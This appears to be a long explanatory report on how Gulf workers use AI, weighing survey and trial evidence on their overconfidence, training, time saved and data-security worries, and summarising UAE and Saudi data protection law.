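| Group in the second experiment | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

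Both groups overrated themselves by nearly the same amount. AI raised the scores, and people's estimates rose with them. The overconfidence was already there.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both experiments, so these ratings accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's errors. The ratings may also partly reflect a general habit of rating oneself highly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that employees who sound confident and knowledgeable need the least supervision.

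The experiments used a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, which averaged 13.65 out of 20 on its own. Current models would answer nearly all of these problems correctly. A participant who copied the AI's answers and estimated their score at 17 might now underestimate it, without having become any better at judging the answers. How accurately people estimate their performance with AI therefore depends partly on the quality of the tool, and a worker's sense of when to trust it can go out of date within months.

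*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a newer experiment, found the opposite error. In it, 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and every group did better on average than it had predicted. The group that had worked without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 of a question, and the group with ordinary AI assistance by 0.53, though the differences between the groups could have arisen by chance. Confidence ratings also separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than in the Fernandes experiments, at 75% without AI and 70% with it. Whether people overrate or underrate themselves evidently depends on the task and the test, so we can't tell from either study which error is more common among shop or clinic staff in the Gulf.

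*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use weakens people's ability to monitor their own thinking and to judge how confident they should be. A plausible explanation is that fast, fluent answers hide the difficulty that would normally prompt people, especially beginners, to slow down and check. Because the review set out to collect negative effects, it is less useful for judging how often they occur.

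### When more confidence would help

How much more confidence would help depends on the task and how much harm a mistake could do. A shop assistant who is too unsure of AI to use it for a product description loses some time, and could easily fix any awkward sentence it wrote. But a pharmacist who trusts AI too much could give a patient the wrong advice.

Microsoft Research, summarising its survey-based work, reports that workers may review AI output less critically when a task seems unimportant and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, a nurse checked a ChatGPT-written pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines, but a sales representative with a daily quota said they had little time to think about the results. More confidence in AI would not relieve that pressure and might make checking even less likely.

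Both explanations probably apply to some of the 61%. The research gives better grounds for improving workers' ability to judge AI output than for trying to raise their general confidence. A follow-up survey could test which explanation matters more by giving workers AI answers from their own line of work, some with deliberate errors, and asking them to mark the errors and estimate how many they had found. If the highly confident workers found more errors than the rest, their confidence would reflect skill. If they only believed they had found more, raising the share of highly confident workers above 39% could make mistakes more likely to reach customers and patients.

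## What training does, and who receives it

Only one in five workers in the Al-Futtaim survey has had extensive AI training, while more than half seem to have an employer that encourages them to use AI. Al Bayan also reports that extensive training makes workers much more confident. If so, training more people would raise the share who feel highly confident above the current 39%. But the share might rise very little if confident people are just more likely to get training.

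### Who gets trained

The 53% figure for encouragement probably reflects workers' own reports about their employer, so two colleagues in the same shop could give different answers. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) analysed Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees. Those who received helpful feedback and trusted their leaders were more likely to say their organisation had a clear AI strategy. Makridis suggests that people infer a strategy more from how their managers behave than from any formal policy. Gulf workers may judge encouragement in the same way.

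If both shares refer to the whole sample, at least 33% of workers (53% − 20%) are encouraged but haven't had extensive training. That is at least 62% of those encouraged. Some of them will have taken a shorter course.

Al Bayan reports that 47% of workers aged 45 and over have had no formal training, but it gives no figure for younger workers, so the size of the age gap is unknown. The 47% is also imprecise. If 15% of the respondents were 45 or older, the figure is based on about 171 people and would have a margin of error of 7.5 points even in a random sample.

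Older workers are also more often managers, and Al Bayan reports that frontline employees benefit least from training. If older workers have less training despite their rank, the age gap among people doing the same job must be wider than the raw figures show. But if many of the older respondents were long-serving technicians and sales staff, part of the age gap may reflect differences between jobs.

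The article gives no numbers for frontline employees. One possible reason they get less training is that a shop can't easily send its cashiers on a course during opening hours. Another is that employers reserve training for the people they expect to use AI most. In the American data, Makridis found that just over 40% of senior leaders used AI at least several times a week in early 2026, compared with just over 20% of employees without managerial duties. The share was about 60% in technology and mathematical work and 15% in hospitality, travel and food. A hotel manager might therefore see little point in training waiters, although a lack of training may be one reason so few of them use AI.

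Staff of small organisations also get little training, though again no figure is given. Cost is an obvious explanation, since a course that costs $5,000 to prepare works out at $500 a head for ten employees and $5 a head for 1,000. In *Trust in AI*, Sameh (2026), the marketing chief of Fortis, describes restaurant owners in the region who run several venues with a tiny back office and choose software that needs as little staff training as possible. The merchants Fortis studied had taken up chatbots on their own, mostly to write social media captions and think up campaigns. Fortis works with such merchants and Sameh argues for simpler software, so he has a commercial reason to stress how little time they have.

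Workers don't seem to feel the lack of training very strongly. In the Al-Futtaim survey, 80% had not had extensive training, but only 25% named too little formal training as an obstacle. Even if everyone who named it belonged to that 80%, more than two-thirds of the group did not name it. Executives are more worried. Mid-East.Info's *World-Leading AI Confidence* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Accenture in which 47% of Middle Eastern leaders called AI skills gaps their top barrier to change, compared with 22% worldwide. It also describes 73% of the region's workforce as "ready for AI training", which could mean willing to take a course or able to benefit from one. Accenture surveyed only organisations with revenue above $500 million, so its results don't apply to small firms.

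### What "2.5 times" could mean

According to Al Bayan, extensive training raises workers' confidence in using AI "by 2.5 times". The article doesn't include the comparison group or the kind of ratio. The calculations below are illustrations that assume the comparison group was everyone without extensive training.

The simplest reading is that the share of highly confident workers is 2.5 times as large among the trained. If x is the share among everyone else, the two groups together must produce the overall 39%:

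0.20 × 2.5x + 0.80x = 0.39

1.3x = 0.39

x = 0.30

So 30% of the other workers would be highly confident, compared with 75% of those with extensive training.

The number could also be a ratio of odds. The odds are the share who are highly confident divided by the share who are not, so a share of 75% means odds of three to one. Analysts often use a method called logistic regression to hold age or job constant, and its results come out as odds ratios, which press offices tend to turn into "times". If t is the share among the trained, then:

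t / (1 − t) = 2.5 × x / (1 − x)

t = 2.5x / (1 + 1.5x)

Putting this into 0.20t + 0.80x = 0.39 and rearranging gives:

1.2x² + 0.715x − 0.39 = 0

The positive solution is x ≈ 0.345, which makes t about 0.57. On this reading, 57% of trained workers are highly confident, compared with 35% of the rest, and the gap is 22 points instead of 45.

Read literally, an increase "by" 2.5 times would make the share 3.5 times as large, although people rarely mean that.

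| Meaning of "2.5 times" | With extensive training | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share is 2.5 times as large | 75% | 30% |
| Odds are 2.5 times as large | 57% | 35% |
| Share is 3.5 times as large | 91% | 26% |

The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the analysts compared extensively trained workers only with untrained ones, and that 30% of the sample had no training and 50% had a little. If the share of highly confident workers is 2.5 times as large among the extensively trained as among the untrained, and the share among those with a little training falls somewhere in between, the share among the extensively trained could be anywhere from 48% to 75%.

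Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce even the 22-point gap in a random sample of about 229 trained workers and 914 others. The gap's margin of error would be about seven points.

### Keen workers and generous employers

A real gap could still be a *selection effect*, a difference caused by who joined a group rather than by what happened to them there. Suppose 300 of 1,000 workers are AI enthusiasts, and that 90% of the enthusiasts and about 17% of the other 700 are highly confident. That makes 390 highly confident workers, or 39%. Now suppose 200 workers, 160 of them enthusiasts, take a course that has no effect on confidence. About 75% of those who took the course would be highly confident, compared with 30% of everyone else, a 2.5-fold difference due entirely to who enrolled.

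Selection would have to be strong for this to happen. In the example, more than half of the enthusiasts took the course, compared with about 6% of other workers. Much weaker selection would produce the odds-ratio figures of 57% and 35%, with 36% of enthusiasts and 13% of other workers taking the course. That seems entirely possible at a company where staff volunteer for training or managers nominate whoever is "good with computers".

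Training also tends to go to people who have other advantages. People Matters' *Gulf nations lead in AI trust, adoption and digital literacy* describes a global study in which younger, university-educated, better-paid, managerial and AI-trained employees were all more confident in AI's potential. In that study, 76% of AI-trained employees and 75% of managers reported benefits such as higher efficiency. Many people are in both groups, so a simple comparison of trained and untrained workers partly compares managers with their staff.

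Employers also differ in what they can pay for. A rich hotel chain can buy courses, a good AI tool and someone to answer questions about it, and any of these might make its staff confident. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including customer support, marketing and teaching. Where employers had done nothing about chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one every day. Where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 93% had used one and 28% used one every day.

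That comparison can't establish how much the training contributed. Workers whose employers encouraged AI used it more regularly and reported greater benefits. Workers with extensive training probably have such employers more often than others do, so some of their confidence may come from the encouragement. Al-Futtaim could check this with the answers it already has by comparing trained and untrained workers of the same rank and sector whose employers all encourage AI. Enthusiasts would still be more likely to seek out training, but differences between employers would matter less.

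In its account of the 2025 survey, BCG also credits leadership and training with building confidence among Gulf workers, but the confidence figure in its Gulf surveys fell that year.

### How a trial would separate the two

Choosing trainees at random would remove selection. An employer with more applicants than places could draw lots among its shop, showroom and clinic staff, train half of them now and train the other half six months later. Until the second half starts, the two groups should differ only in training and in small ways due to chance. More than 30,000 Al-Futtaim employees had not joined the company's AI learning programmes by the summer of 2026, so Al-Futtaim could run such a trial itself.

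The researchers would need to count everyone in the group the draw assigned them to, including people who skipped the sessions. Dropping the absentees would reintroduce selection bias, because keen workers are more likely to attend. The researchers would also need to measure more than confidence, for instance with records of actual AI use and a test of how well workers spot its mistakes.

A standard formula gives the number of people required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares:

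n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If training raised the share of highly confident workers from 39% to 49%, a randomised trial would need about 380 people per group to detect the change, or 760 altogether, which is fewer than answered the Al-Futtaim survey. Detecting a five-point rise would take about 1,520 per group. Colleagues pass on tips, so it would be safer to randomly assign whole shops than individual workers, though that takes more people.

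*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is the registration for a large trial of this kind at a European bank. The plan is to assign about 10,000 employees at random to four equal groups. One gets short, specialised AI training, another gets emails that encourage use and share examples, a third gets both, and the fourth gets neither. This design can show whether training adds anything to the emails. The main measure is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, which doesn't depend on memory but doesn't show whether the messages were useful. A voluntary survey covers confidence. OpenAI employees are among the investigators, and the company benefits when people send more messages. The interventions were due to run from 18 May to 14 June 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

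### What trials have found so far

The clearest evidence that a little training can help comes from a trial with law students. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 of them an exam on spotting the legal issues in a case. Some had no access to AI, some could choose to use a language model, and some had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. It also raised grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade, compared with access alone. Students with access but no training did no better than those without AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

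Chen and Bao's best estimate is that training helped mainly by persuading more students to use AI, not by improving how well it was used by those who would have used it anyway, though the uncertainty is wide. If the whole average gain of 0.27 grade points came from the extra 15% of students who took up AI, each of them would have improved by 1.8 points (0.27 / 0.15), or about two letter grades. Spread over all 41% who used it, the gain would be about 0.66 points each. Either gain would be remarkably large for ten minutes of training, so the true average effect may well be smaller than 0.27.

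If training works mainly by turning non-users into users, it has less to offer Gulf workers, 82% of whom already use AI every week. Training might still help the older and frontline workers who have had none.

A trial at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. is closer to Al-Futtaim's sectors. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 full-time employees who already had access to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. One group had standard training in Copilot's features and basic prompts. The other learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", or a smart intern who needs context and feedback, and practised refining its answers over several rounds. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI at Gap, covering privacy, job losses and energy use. An AI model graded the responses out of 20.

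The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the standard group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than two-thirds of the documents had full marks, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers compared the shares of perfect scores instead. In the thought-partner group, 77% of documents were perfect, compared with 62% in the standard group. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and it leaves out people who never handed in a document, who made up 55% of the thought-partner group and 37% of the standard group. When everyone assigned to each group is counted, the thought-partner group no longer has an advantage, since 67 of its 194 people (35%) produced a perfect document, compared with 76 of 194 (39%) in the standard group.

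Other problems make the result hard to interpret. The standard group worked in the morning and the thought-partner group in the afternoon, after a more frustrating first task. Human graders were much stricter than the AI, giving an average of 11.8 to the documents they checked. Both groups received some training, so the trial can't show whether training is better than none. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but they report most of these weaknesses themselves.

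Neither of these trials shows whether training helps people catch AI's mistakes, which would matter most in a clinic or a pharmacy. Two related trials with doctors don't answer this question either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan randomly gave doctors either error-free AI advice or advice containing errors. All the doctors had AI training, so the trial can test whether trained doctors are vulnerable to bad advice, but not whether they are less vulnerable than untrained ones. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limit, because all 60 participants had training before they were randomly assigned to groups.

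Some researchers compare different trials instead. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning in one trial, and that other work suggests larger benefits when AI comes with training. But separate trials usually involve different doctors, cases and AI models, any of which could explain the difference in results.

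### Lessons about the tool and practice on real work

A class on AI usually covers what the tool can do and how to write a prompt. Practice means people bring their own tasks, try the tool on them and get feedback on the result. A car salesman might learn in class that a chatbot can summarise documents, then find in practice that it mixes up the warranty terms of two models.

Practice is likely to work better, since what people need to check varies from job to job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, ran an experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. People's skill in getting, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted how much they improved, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan recommend short training in these skills, along with simple standard procedures. The experiment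 did not randomly assign the skills, though, so the people who checked answers well may have been more careful learners in general.

The study's advice on procedures also needs some care. Giving participants maps of the main concepts made results more even, but a set procedure went badly at Gap. Before the individual task, Farach and colleagues had some pairs of employees meet by video, discuss a plan aloud and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript. Of these 97 pairs, 71 finished a document, compared with 93 of the 97 pairs who worked however they liked, and their average score was 10.7 out of 22 instead of 15.6. The AI grader favoured longer documents, which accounts for about a third of the difference in scores, and many pairs had trouble connecting to the call. Unlike a concept map, which leaves people free to work in their own way, the Gap procedure dictated every step and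 depended on the video call.

No trial described here compares classroom instruction with the same amount of practice on people's own tasks. The thought-partner sessions at Gap combined guided practice with a different way of thinking about AI, so even a clear success wouldn't have shown which part worked. Training companies run practice-based courses, but usually without a comparison group. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here’s What We Learned* (2026) describes a programme built around real contracts, compliance work and litigation. It also cites a survey of 200 legal professionals in which fewer than a third felt very confident using AI for legal work, even though more than 80% of legal teams had broad access to it. The survey shows demand for help but doesn't show whether the programme provides it.

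The strongest evidence that people need more than lessons about the tool comes from a trial that Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran with 515 start-ups, described in *Mapping AI into Production*. Every company received access to advanced AI models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. Compared with the rest, the companies that studied other firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

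Both groups had the technical training, so it can't explain the difference. Finding good uses for AI in one's own work seems to be a separate skill, and examples from other companies can help people learn it. The revenue gains were concentrated among the most successful tenth of companies, so a typical firm gained much less than the average. Founders can also change how their whole company works within days, while a shop assistant who thinks of a better way to use AI usually has to ask a manager first.

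## Whether AI saves these workers time

In the Al-Futtaim survey, 73% of workers said AI had improved their productivity. Productivity normally means output per hour, so it rises when people do the same work in less time or more work in the same time. The 73% figure doesn't show how large the improvement was, since it counts a receptionist who saves two minutes a day on emails the same as an analyst who finishes a report two days early. Some workers may also have counted feeling less rushed or writing better English as improved productivity.

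The only published finding that mentions hours is that extensive training doubles a worker's chances of saving about four hours or more a week, according to Al Bayan. (The Arabic verb usually means "double", though it can also mean "multiply".) Four hours is a tenth of a 40-hour week. The finding compares the share of workers who save that much time with and without extensive training, but neither share is public. The shares could be 15% without extensive training and 30% with it, or 40% and 80%.

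The chance of passing a threshold can double while the average hardly changes. Suppose two out of ten workers without extensive training save four hours a week and the other eight save three and a half, an average of 3.6 hours. If four out of ten workers with extensive training save four hours and the other six save three and a half, the chance of saving four hours has doubled, but the average is 3.7 hours, only six minutes more. The true difference in the average could also be several hours. As with confidence, keen users may have been more likely to get the training.

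In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that training alone was not associated with larger time savings. Training without encouragement from the employer was associated with smaller reported benefits from chatbots. They suspect that such courses aim mainly to prevent misuse. Where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. In the Gulf, a course on data rules and a course on writing quotations faster could both count as extensive training but have very different effects on a worker's time.

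### How many hours workers report

Other surveys asked about hours directly. Dayanand's *AI could do half their job, 60% of GCC workers say* reports the Gulf results of BCG's 2026 survey, and Al Bayan's article of 25 October gives the Workday survey's average for the UAE. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of scientists in the United States and Britain. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated savings as a share of working time in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the Danish study.

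| Survey | Who answered | Reported saving per week |
|---|---|---|
| BCG, in Dayanand | Frontline white-collar staff in four Gulf states | 58% save eight hours or more |
| Codreanu and colleagues | 637 scientists | Nearly seven hours on average |
| Workday, in Al Bayan | Employees in the UAE | 3.6 hours on average |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users in 11 occupations, late 2024 | 2.8% of working hours, or about 1.1 hours in a 40-hour week |

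The two Gulf figures don't fit together well. If 58% of people save at least eight hours, as BCG reports, the average saving is at least 4.6 hours, even if everyone else saves nothing. Workday's average is 3.6 hours, which means that at most 45% of people can be saving eight hours. BCG's figure rests on only about 120 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nine points, but even 49%, the bottom of that range, would be too high. Different kinds of respondents or the age of Workday's answers could explain the conflict.

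BCG's figure is also hard to square with Al-Futtaim's. Suppose 58% of Al-Futtaim's respondents saved even four hours a week, and that the fifth with extensive training were twice as likely to do so as everyone else. If y is the share among everyone else, then:

0.20 × 2y + 0.80y = 0.58

y = 0.48

About 97% of the trained workers would then be saving half a day a week, which is hard to believe when the sample includes shop and hotel workers. Either far fewer than 58% save that much, or the doubling refers to odds rather than shares.

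The time scientists save with AI is a poor guide to how much shop staff could save, because scientists spend much of their time reading, writing and analysing data. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations. Google and Google DeepMind researchers led the study, and Google sells AI.

Managers seem to save more time than their staff, or at least think they do. In BCG's Gulf sample, 67% of managers and leaders reported saving eight hours or more, nine points above frontline employees. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports a sharper split, in which bosses say AI has shortened the day and most ordinary workers disagree. A manager who spends the morning on reports and email can give a chatbot more work than someone serving customers can, so Al-Futtaim's 73% may hide a similar difference between managers and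 staff.

### Programmers who felt faster than they were

To say how much time AI saved, a worker has to compare how long a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. An experiment can replace that guess with measurements from a comparison group that works without AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment, run at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in software projects they had worked on for about five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. At that rate, a task that would have taken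 two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it, compared with the one hour and 36 minutes implied by the programmers' later estimate.

The programmers logged their own times, so this result also depends on self-reports. But recording how long a task just took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken another way.

The slowdown is out of date because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and today's models are far more capable. The setting was also hard for AI because the projects were large and mature, the quality standards were strict, and the programmers already knew the code well. The 39-point gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured may persist with newer tools, because it comes from the difficulty of estimating time saved, though 16 programmers is a small sample. They made this error even though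 the researchers had given them a live introduction to the main AI tool.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges were 38% less to 9% more for the returning programmers and 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

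METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR asked had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to log their time. The tools in the trial are also about a year old now.

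The gains people report from AI can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians were 1.4 to 2 times. AI can make people much faster at tasks that matter little. For example, a shop manager who uses it to produce an illustrated staff newsletter in one hour instead of six may report five hours saved, even if she would never have made a newsletter without it.

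METR found other signs of exaggeration. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. But METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so part of the difference may be due to better AI. With today's tools, the 73% of Gulf workers who believe AI makes them more productive are more likely to be right than the programmers METR studied in early 2025 were. The Gulf workers' estimates of how many hours they save are much less reliable.

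### Customer service, writing tasks and Danish pay records

Customer service is closer to Al-Futtaim's sectors than programming is. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a study by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond in which a GPT-based assistant raised the productivity of customer and IT support agents by 15%, with larger gains for the less experienced. The company they studied introduced the assistant in stages, and they measured how many problems agents solved per hour, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The assistant was older than ChatGPT, so a current one might help more, particularly in shops and hotels where many of the staff are new.

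In an experiment by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks typical of marketing and personnel work by 37%, or about ten minutes per task. People spent around three minutes getting a text from ChatGPT and another 14 editing it.

Gains like these are smaller as a share of a whole job. If a hotel employee spends a tenth of a 40-hour week writing to guests and AI cuts that time by 37%, the employee saves about an hour and a half, or 3.7% of the week. Danish users reported saving 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot, but the typical user did so only every third or fourth day, which brought the average down to 2.8% of working hours. The average saving ranged from 6.8% among marketing professionals whose employers encouraged AI to 0.6% among teachers whose schools did not.

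Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the survey answers to official records of earnings and hours. They used *difference-in-differences*, a method that compares the change among chatbot users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the change among similar non-users. If users' pay had risen by 5% and non-users' by 4%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. They found no effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, and their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains.

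The company financial data available to the researchers ended in 2022, so they could measure pay and hours but couldn't test whether firms produced or sold more. A worker who saves an hour and spends it on another task will have the same recorded hours, and the same pay unless the employer rewards the extra work. Output could therefore have risen without changing the Danish records. The records do make it unlikely that chatbots had shortened the average user's week by much, since 2% of 40 hours is 48 minutes. They end almost two years before Al-Futtaim published its survey, and the AI available in 2024 was much weaker than what was available by then.

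### Where a saved hour goes

A service adviser at a car dealership who saves an hour a week by using AI to write repair summaries will probably fill that hour with other work. In the newer version of the Danish study, 85% of users said they used the time they saved for other job tasks, and about 30% spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure time. Scientists also put most of their saved time into more research.

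The other work may be something she already had to do, or it may be new. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned a poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based jobs in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* reports that 26% of AI users put saved time into extra work. That is a much smaller share than the 85% of Danish users who moved it to "other" tasks, but 46% in the American poll said they had to handle more after they started using AI.

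A survey by the staffing company TASC found that 86% of UAE workers had more responsibilities, according to TradeArabia's *86% of UAE workers report more job responsibilities despite AI* (2026). TradeArabia describes AI as saving employees time while their jobs expand, but that doesn't mean AI caused the expansion. In a separate study, eight in ten UAE professionals said their jobs had grown, which Gokulan's *Doing more for the same pay?* connects with unpaid duties and longer hours. The service adviser may have more customers because AI freed up her time, because a colleague left and the dealership didn't hire a replacement, or both. Al Bayan reports that 33% of organisations in the Workday survey use AI to take on more work without adding staff.

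Workers may spend some of the hour checking AI output. The Workday respondents who saved 3.6 hours a week also spent 3.4 hours clarifying, correcting or rewriting AI output that wasn't good enough. If the 3.6 hours is the saving before corrections, only 12 minutes are left. If respondents had already subtracted the corrections, AI saved them seven hours and they kept 3.6. Al Bayan doesn't specify which. *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that scientists also lose some of the time AI saves them to checking its output.

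Checking can also fall to someone other than the person who used AI. If the adviser's AI-written summary names the wrong part, the mechanic loses the time the adviser saved, but a survey would record only the adviser's saving. In Denmark, 4% of workers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI. Among teachers the share was 10%, largely because they had to watch for and respond to pupils' use of AI.

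Employers often leave staff to decide what to do with the time AI saves. Dayanand reports that 66% of the frontline employees BCG surveyed worldwide got little or no guidance on this, and that more than half did not spend the time on strategic work. Rest is also a reasonable use of the time, since it can make a job better even if it doesn't raise output. In the Gulf, 69% of frontline employees told BCG they enjoyed work more after adopting AI. Higher pay is less likely, as Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in 2025 that only 3% to 7% of Danish workers' productivity gains reached them as earnings.

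A saved hour can also be lost without anyone wasting it. It may come in pieces of two or three minutes between customers, too short for anything else. A shop that opens for 12 hours needs someone at the till for all 12, however quickly the manager writes the rota. The saving might then mean shorter queues or a calmer shift, which wouldn't show up in payroll records.

Faster work at one stage can lengthen the wait at the next. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. At the dealership, the adviser can use her extra hour to book in more cars, but if the mechanics are already busy, the cars will stand outside for longer. To find out whether it had gained anything, the dealership could measure the repairs completed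 per working hour and the number of customers who came back with the same fault.

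## Data security, trust and managers' own use of AI

Al Bayan reports that 36% of workers in the Al-Futtaim survey see data security as an obstacle to using AI, ahead of a lack of formal training (25%) and time pressure (24%). In a random sample of this size, an 11-point lead would be hard to attribute to chance, but another sample might well reverse the order of training and time pressure.

It isn't clear whether workers could name more than one obstacle. If they could name only one, 15% named something else or nothing. If they could name several, the share who named none of these three could be from 15% to 64%.

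"Data security" could also cover different experiences. One worker may be afraid of leaking a customer's details, another may work for a company that blocks chatbots on its computers, and a third may not want the boss to read her prompts. Better security training might help the first worker, but the second needs a tool the company approves of.

Most of these workers say AI makes them more productive, but time pressure is still an obstacle because learning to use AI takes time before it saves any. Someone who spends five hours learning and then saves half an hour a week needs ten weeks to break even, and a shop supervisor during the Ramadan rush may not have the five hours. Haste also makes data leaks more likely, because pasting in a whole customer record is quicker than removing the names first.

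Workers elsewhere reported different worries in a 2026 survey described in Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed*. Their top three concerns were becoming too dependent on AI (42%), losing skills (35%) and inaccuracies (28%). Data security was not among them, so either fewer people chose it or the questionnaire didn't offer it. A concern is also not quite the same as an obstacle, since people can worry about losing skills and still use AI often.

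### Where a customer's data goes

Suppose a hotel receptionist in Riyadh has to answer an email from a guest complaining that noise from the next room gave her a migraine. The email includes the guest's name, phone number and passport number. The receptionist pastes it into a free chatbot on her own phone and asks for a polite reply.

Encryption protects the text on its way to the chatbot provider's servers, which may be in another country, but the provider's system has to decrypt it to produce an answer. Answering doesn't change the model, so the guest's name doesn't become part of it at that point.

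The longer-term risk comes from the copies. The provider normally saves the conversation in the receptionist's personal account and may keep a copy for a while after she deletes it. Its staff may read some conversations to check for abuse. Depending on the provider and her settings, the provider may also train a later model on the text. Models occasionally reproduce pieces of their training data, and removing one person's details from a trained model is very difficult.

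The hotel has no contract with the provider that covers this conversation, no record of it and no way to delete it. If the receptionist changes jobs, she will still have the guest's details. If somebody steals her password, the hotel will probably never find out.

If she uses a chatbot that the hotel has approved and signs in with her work account, the guest's email still goes to another company's servers, but the hotel has control over it. Business contracts typically forbid the provider to train models on the customer's data and set a date for deleting it, and some also fix the country where it is stored. The hotel can close the account when she leaves, check the logs after a mistake and use software that removes passport numbers before the text is sent.

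These protections only work if someone at the hotel has set them up. In a small business, "approved" may only mean that the manager said yes. An approved assistant can also create a risk that a free chatbot doesn't, because companies often connect it to their own files. If the hotel has set the permissions badly, a receptionist who asks about staff rotas could get a colleague's salary in the answer. With either tool, she can still send the reply to the wrong guest.

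### What UAE and Saudi law require

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both have a general data protection law. The UAE's is the *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (UAE Legislation, 2021). Saudi Arabia's is the *Personal Data Protection Law*, whose official English text comes from the Ministry of Investment (MISA, 2025). Both laws distinguish a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the example, the hotel is the controller.

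| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Using data without consent | Only in listed cases, such as carrying out a contract with the customer | Only in listed cases, including the company's legitimate interests if the data isn't sensitive |
| Using data for a new purpose | The new purpose must be similar or close to the old one | The company needs consent or another listed reason |
| Choosing a processor | It must offer sufficient guarantees, follow instructions and erase the data afterwards | It must offer the necessary guarantees, and the company must monitor it |
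| Sending data abroad | To countries with proper protection, or on another basis such as a contract or explicit consent | For permitted purposes, with as little data as possible and normally only where protection is equivalent |
| After a breach | The company must tell the data office, and the customer if it harms privacy | The company must tell the regulator, and the customer if it causes harm |
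| Penalties | The cabinet sets them in a separate decision | A warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), which can double for repeat violations |

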